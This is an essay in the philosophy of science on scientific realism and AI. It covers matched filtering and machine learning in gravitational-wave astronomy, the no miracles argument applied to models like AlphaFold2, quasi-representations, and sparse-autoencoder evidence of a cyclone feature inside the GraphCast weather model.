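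Gravitational waves are ripples in space produced by events such as black hole collisions. In the detectors of the American observatory LIGO, a passing wave changes the length of a four-kilometre arm by less than a thousandth of the width of a proton. Vibrations in the ground and equipment easily hide a change that small. Astronomers therefore mostly use matched filtering, in which they calculate the expected signal from a given collision in advance and compare this template with the data.

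They multiply each reading by the corresponding point on the template and add up the results. If the template matches, the signal's contributions add up, while the noise's largely cancel out because they are negative about as often as positive. The signal's total grows in proportion to the number of readings, but the noise's total typically grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. If the signal is a tenth as strong as the noise in each reading, then after 10,000 readings its total is typically ten times the noise's.

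The templates come from Einstein's general theory of relativity. According to *Embracing Methodological Pluralism*, a talk at a 2026 meeting of historians of science, the first direct detection of gravitational waves, in 2015, relied on decades of work on these templates. The equations that describe two black holes spiralling towards each other fail when the black holes merge, so researchers had to combine several methods, including large computer simulations. A signal from a source that nobody has modelled may match none of the templates. Astronomers also run searches that look for any burst of energy reaching several detectors at once, and one of these picked up the 2015 signal first. But these searches are generally less sensitive to faint signals than a search with the right template.

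How useful computers are to the realist thus depends on what they search. A computer can compare the data with templates for a huge number of black-hole masses and spins, but all of these templates are based on general relativity. However thorough the search, it does not test rival theories that nobody has thought of.

Machine learning can make the search less dependent on templates. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes GWAK, a system built by a team from MIT and the universities of Minnesota and Pennsylvania. GWAK uses a neural network that compresses a stretch of data into a short summary and then tries to rebuild the original. The summary keeps the structure of a signal and loses most of the random noise, so GWAK can flag unusual signals without an exact model of them. People still label some of the examples it learns from, so their ideas about signals influence what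 it finds.

In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion argues against the view that the theory built into such systems severely limits how new their results can be. Even if Champion is right, a person or another AI system still has to come up with a theory to explain an unexplained signal. If GWAK searched for years and found nothing strange, that would count against rivals to Einstein's theory that predict strange signals, but not against those whose predictions are indistinguishable from his with the detectors.

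In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford argues that modern science has made the problem worse, because professional careers, peer review and very large projects discourage scientists from pursuing unorthodox theories. Gravitational-wave astronomy is a clear example of such a project, with many researchers sharing a few expensive detectors. The point about peer review is awkward for Rowbottom, given his reply to Heesen and Bright.

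In *On finding what you're (not) looking for*, a talk given in October 2024, Curtis-Trudel argued that it remains uncertain whether deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, will drive discovery in this field, and that researchers should look more at how it can improve their existing methods. Its main benefit would often be to let astronomers investigate puzzling signals while giving up less of their other work. Nikhef's *Gravitational wave detectors use "autotune" for the first time* (2026) reports a later success that fits this description, in which astronomers used AI to recover two signals from partly malfunctioning detectors. Both signals came from colliding black holes, a kind of source astronomers already knew. If AI lets astronomers investigate more of the signals they cannot explain, they may think of more rivals to general relativity. Realists could then say that scientists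 had become better at finding alternatives, but each serious new rival would also be one that scientists had previously missed.

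## The argument that successful AI models represent the world

Realists often answer doubts about unconceived alternatives with the no miracles argument, which the American philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous in 1975. Scientists keep making correct predictions, often about things nobody had observed when they devised their theories. This would be astonishing luck if the theories were badly wrong, so realists conclude that they are at least approximately true. In two papers in the journal *Synthese*, Rowbottom and his colleagues ask whether the same reasoning applies to AI models, which also make many correct predictions.

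### Base rates

The simplest version of the argument concerns one theory at a time. A theory is likely to succeed if it is approximately true and unlikely to succeed otherwise, so a successful theory is probably approximately true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?*, reject this version because it commits the base rate fallacy by ignoring how common true theories are.

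Suppose an approximately true theory has a 90 per cent chance of success and any other theory has a 10 per cent chance. If only 10 theories in 1,000 are approximately true, about 9 of them and 99 of the other 990 will succeed. A successful theory then has only about an 8 per cent chance of being approximately true. A realist could assume that approximately true theories are much more common, but anti-realists deny this, so the assumption would beg the question.

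Rowbottom and his colleagues therefore use a version from the philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, which takes account of how often theories in a field succeed. People can estimate this without first agreeing on which theories are true. If T means that a theory is approximately true and S that it succeeds, then:

P(T) = [P(S) − P(S given not-T)] ÷ [P(S given T) − P(S given not-T)]

In their example, 30 per cent of theories succeed, and the chance of success is again 0.9 for approximately true theories and 0.1 for the rest. The formula gives (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25, so 250 theories in 1,000 are approximately true. Of these, 225 succeed, along with 75 of the other 750. A successful theory therefore has a 225 in 300, or 75 per cent, chance of being approximately true, even though most theories fail.

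The argument fails if the success rate is lower. If 15 per cent of theories succeed, the formula gives 0.0625, and a successful theory has only a 37.5 per cent chance of being approximately true. On these figures, more than 18 per cent of theories must succeed for a successful one to be more likely than not to be approximately true.

The result also depends on the 10 per cent chance of success for theories that are not approximately true, which is the figure the argument from unconceived alternatives puts in doubt. If it were 25 per cent and the overall success rate stayed at 30 per cent, a successful theory would have only about a 23 per cent chance of being approximately true. Rowbottom and his colleagues claim that a matching argument about AI is just as good as the no miracles argument, not that the no miracles argument is sound.

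### From theories to AI models

Machine learning once seemed to support anti-realism. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, call its outputs "naked predictions", meaning numbers that come with no account of what exists. If such numbers can be as accurate as the predictions of a good theory, success does not seem to require a true representation of the world. Rowbottom and his colleagues consider whether such a representation might be hidden inside the model.

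Their AI version replaces "approximately true" with "accurately represents its target", where the target is whatever the model makes predictions about. An AI model is likely to succeed if it accurately represents its target and unlikely to if it does not. If enough scientific AI models succeed, a successful one probably represents its target accurately. The calculation is the same as before, but AI models differ from theories in three ways that might make the replacement illegitimate.

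One objection is that a neural network contains no sentences, so nothing in it seems capable of being true. Rowbottom and his colleagues reply that truth is only one kind of accuracy. A map can show the length of the Nile correctly even though it is not a sentence. Many philosophers of science think of theories as collections of models, and models can be more or less accurate rather than simply true or false. The simple pendulum equation is an example. Realists who think of theories this way were already relying on accuracy.

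It is harder to say what makes something a representation. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that resemblance is not enough. Any two things resemble each other in some way, and a sitter resembles a portrait as much as the portrait resembles the sitter, but only the portrait represents the other. Giere concluded that people have to decide what a model stands for and which similarities matter. Mauricio Suárez holds that a model represents something only if competent, informed people can use it to draw conclusions about that thing. Florian Boge wrote in 2021 that, without a human interpreter, talk of representations inside a network is at best a metaphor. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), Boge observed that one can see these networks as nothing but mathematical functions that an algorithm has fitted to data.

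Rowbottom and his colleagues answer that Giere's examples show only that a representation must be about its target, not that a person has to make it so. Many psychologists and philosophers think that brain states represent things, although nobody assigned them a meaning. Some explain this by what causes the states, some by their structure and some by their function. All three explanations are compatible with representations in an artificial network, and many realists already accept one of them. However, none of these explanations implies that any particular network contains representations.

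The last difference is that nobody can point to a theory inside an AI model. Rowbottom and his colleagues reply that no theory makes predictions by itself. In 1846, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out where to look for Neptune using Newton's laws, observations of Uranus, estimates of the planets' masses, and a simplified model of the solar system that treated each planet as a point. The no miracles argument must therefore concern the accuracy of everything used to make a prediction, taken together, and one can likewise ask whether an AI model as a whole is accurate.

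This reply weakens the conclusion. Le Verrier also relied on the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, which suggested that the new planet would be about twice as far out as Uranus. Neptune is about 1.6 times as far out, and the law is not even approximately true. Astronomers could discover this because they could test the law separately. An AI model might contain something equally wrong that nobody could find.

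### AlphaFold2 and the comparative claim

Rowbottom and his colleagues test the argument on AlphaFold2, the model for predicting protein structures that they also discuss in their work on evidence. In 2020 it won CASP14, a competition to predict protein structures that experimenters had worked out but not yet made public. Its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the runner-up.

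AlphaFold2 first compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives to form a hypothesis about which parts lie close together. It then converts this into positions in space and refines them repeatedly. Its designers built in some geometry, such as the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined. Rowbottom and his colleagues argue that the model would be much less likely to predict so well if its hypotheses regularly broke such rules. They do not claim to know what its representations are, since nobody can fully translate what it has learned into principles biologists could use.

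DeepMind kept adjusting its model until its answers were right. Rowbottom and his colleagues argue that this training explains how the company got a successful model, but not why that model succeeds. They borrow the argument from the realist Jarrett Leplin, who argued that strict qualifying rounds explain why only great players reach a Wimbledon final, but not what makes those particular players great. An exact copy of the model that appeared on DeepMind's servers without any training would predict just as well.

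The paper concludes that the AI argument succeeds if and only if the original argument does. A realist who accepts the original should believe that successful AI models contain accurate representations, even when scientists built them only to predict. An anti-realist who finds it incredible that a prediction tool contains a hidden, accurate account of nature can instead conclude that something is wrong with the original argument too. A cognitive instrumentalist can therefore help to write the paper without conceding anything to realism. But this reasoning will persuade only people who find the AI conclusion incredible, and many scientists already say that AlphaFold2 represents protein structure.

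### Quasi-representations

Rowbottom and his colleagues had treated the AI argument as no weaker than the original. The abstract of a later talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, raises two doubts about that claim and offers a new argument in response. In the published version of this argument, in *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) now conclude only that successful AI models contain quasi-representations, which would be representations if they were also about something.

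Suppose the cracks in a pavement happen to match the street plan of a nearby town. They do not represent the town, because nobody drew them and the town had no influence on them. But a visitor could use a copy of them to find the station, and the match between the cracks and the streets would be enough to explain the visitor's success.

The change also removes a problem with the imaginary copy of AlphaFold2. On many functional theories of representation, a state represents something because evolution or learning shaped it to track that thing. A copy that appeared from nowhere would have no such history, so on these theories it would represent nothing. It would still predict well, so representation could not explain its success. Quasi-representation could, because the copy would have the same internal structure as the original.

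Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel consider the new argument more plausible because its conclusion is weaker. They also think people on different sides of the realism debate can accept it. A selective realist, who believes only some parts or features of successful theories, could say the model matches only the structure of its target. An anti-realist could say it matches patterns in what people observe.

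A weaker conclusion may also be less informative, and Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend the argument against charges of underspecification and triviality. A biologist learns little from being told that something inside AlphaFold2 matches something about proteins. The original argument has a similar weakness, because calling a theory "approximately true" does not specify which parts of it are right. Triviality is the more serious charge. Any process that reliably turns sequences into correct shapes must match the facts somehow, and if that is all a quasi-representation is, the conclusion adds nothing to the claim that the model succeeds. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel do exclude success on a model's own training examples, so a model that had only memorised those would not qualify. To answer the charge fully, they need cases in which a model predicts new examples well without quasi-representing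 its intended target.

### Whether AI models make novel predictions

*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti 2026) provides a case of this kind. Philosophers say a theory accommodates a result if somebody built it to fit that result, and predicts the result otherwise. Einstein did not design general relativity to make starlight bend near the Sun, so it was impressive when astronomers observed it. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that most correct outputs of AI models are closer to accommodation, even when the model has never seen the input before.

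They trained a network to recognise breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital, then tested it on new images from that hospital and from another, which prepares and stains its slides differently. They measured how often the network gave a randomly chosen cancerous image a higher score than a healthy one. It did so 98 per cent of the time at the first hospital and 94 per cent at the second. Success on new images from the first hospital alone would not show that the network had learned what cancer looks like, because it might have relied partly on how that hospital prepares its slides.

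Success at the second hospital is better evidence, but Pizzochero and Ratti think it still rests mostly on patterns from the training images. They devised a score, from 0 for pure accommodation to 1 for pure prediction, that measures how far an input lies from its nearest training examples in the network's internal space. The median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones, so the network tended to fail on inputs that required more prediction. They also tested ESM-2, a much larger protein model from Meta, on 300 proteins that entered a database about five years after the model's training data ended. They hid some of each protein's amino acids for the model to fill in, and its correct answers had a median score of 0.17.

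According to Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel, this leaves the argument with a dilemma. If empirical success requires genuinely novel predictions, AI models rarely achieve it, and the argument has nothing to explain. If correct answers on unfamiliar inputs are enough, the success is no miracle, because training selected the model for the patterns that produce those answers.

Rowbottom can repeat that training explains how we got the model rather than why it works. He could also question the score, which measures distance in a space that the network has learned. A network that has learned what cancer looks like should place a new tumour close to the old ones, however much the staining differs, so a low score may indicate accurate representation. Pizzochero and Ratti themselves say that success at a second hospital should make us more confident that a network has found the patterns that matter.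 They also think such patterns are close to what Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel mean by quasi-representations.

The comparative claim is more vulnerable. Einstein relied on general principles that did not come from the data, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that part of what his theory predicted about starlight followed from these principles. In their view, almost everything an AI model gets right depends on patterns in its training data. A realist who thinks that only novel predictions need a special explanation could then accept the original no miracles argument and reject the AI version. To answer such a realist, Rowbottom would have to show that success in accommodating known data also needs explaining, or that theories depend on old data more than realists admit.

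### Evidence from inside GraphCast

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel's main example is GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model that Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues introduced in *GraphCast*. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and then uses its own predictions as input to forecast further ahead. GraphCast learned from about 40 years of weather data, whereas conventional forecasting programs solve equations from physics.

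Ben-Bouallègue (2026), in *What is a realistic forecast?*, writes that AI weather models have improved on standard measures of average error, but that people often question how realistic their forecasts are. When a storm's path is uncertain, a model can reduce its average error by predicting a weak, blurred storm over a wide area, although no real storm looks like that. The no miracles argument assumes that inaccurate models are unlikely to succeed, which is less plausible if the measure of success sometimes rewards inaccuracy.

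Researchers can also look for quasi-representations directly. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, examined the middle of GraphCast's 16 processing layers, where the model stores 512 numbers for each of about 41,000 points on the globe. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of numbers as a combination of at most 32 features from a list of 4,096. One feature was active mainly where there were tropical cyclones. As a cyclone detector, it scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed storms and false alarms, while the best single artificial neuron scored 0.01.

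MacMillan and Ouellette then changed this feature while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in 2021. Strengthening it by 5 or 10 per cent produced a stronger hurricane, and weakening it produced a weaker one, on roughly the same path. The winds and air pressure around the eye still balanced each other as physics requires. When they strengthened the feature by 50 per cent, the storm grew out of control.

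This is good evidence for a quasi-representation of cyclones, and it helps answer the charge of triviality, because the search could have failed. Some of the features it found follow GraphCast's grid and often have nothing to do with the weather. Two others track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette show only a correlation for the sea-ice features. Sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, so a feature that followed the calendar might look much the same. They also leave open whether the realistic response to their changes comes from the cyclone feature or from later layers correcting the disturbance. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) extends the search for cyclone features to all 16 layers.

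Cyclones are observable, however, so an instrumentalist can accept all of this. A feature inside AlphaFold2 that matched the forces between atoms would matter more to the realism debate.

The *Synthese* papers also have consequences for explainable AI (XAI), the attempt to make opaque AI systems understandable. Rowbottom and his colleagues wrote in 2024 that, if their argument is sound, an XAI method for science should uncover the representations that a model actually uses. Many methods do not. Some highlight the parts of an image that most affected the answer, without showing how the model represents them. Others build a simpler model that gives similar answers but may reach them differently. MacMillan and Ouellette's method comes closer, because they altered something inside GraphCast and observed the effect. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024)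 also favour studying a model's internal mechanisms, because they think piecemeal explanations fail to show how the whole system works.

Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that such methods mainly explain the network rather than the part of the world that scientists want to understand. Learning that GraphCast uses information about cyclones does not by itself give a meteorologist a model to reason with. Kieval thinks a network can be a scientific representation if its designers used knowledge of the target to decide how to build it. By that standard, AlphaFold2 is a stronger candidate than most networks because geometry and evolutionary comparisons are built into it. Quasi-representations can explain why a model succeeds despite Kieval's objection, since a hidden match can produce correct answers whether or not anybody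 can use it. But scientists who want to learn from the model still need something they can understand.

A successful model may also contain no single account of its target. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that these models do represent their targets, but in a highly idealised way. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), Freeborn argues that they can often understand a target, though their understanding falls short of the scientific ideal. Freeborn adds in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026) that training usually produces a patchwork of partial solutions, because there is little pressure to unify them once the network's predictions are good enough. Such a model could succeed without containing anything accurate about its target as a whole.

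GraphCast's cyclone feature is active in all the major ocean basins, which suggests the model does not treat each region's storms separately. Storms more extreme than any in the training data would be a harder test, and some researchers have argued that AI weather models predict such extremes badly.
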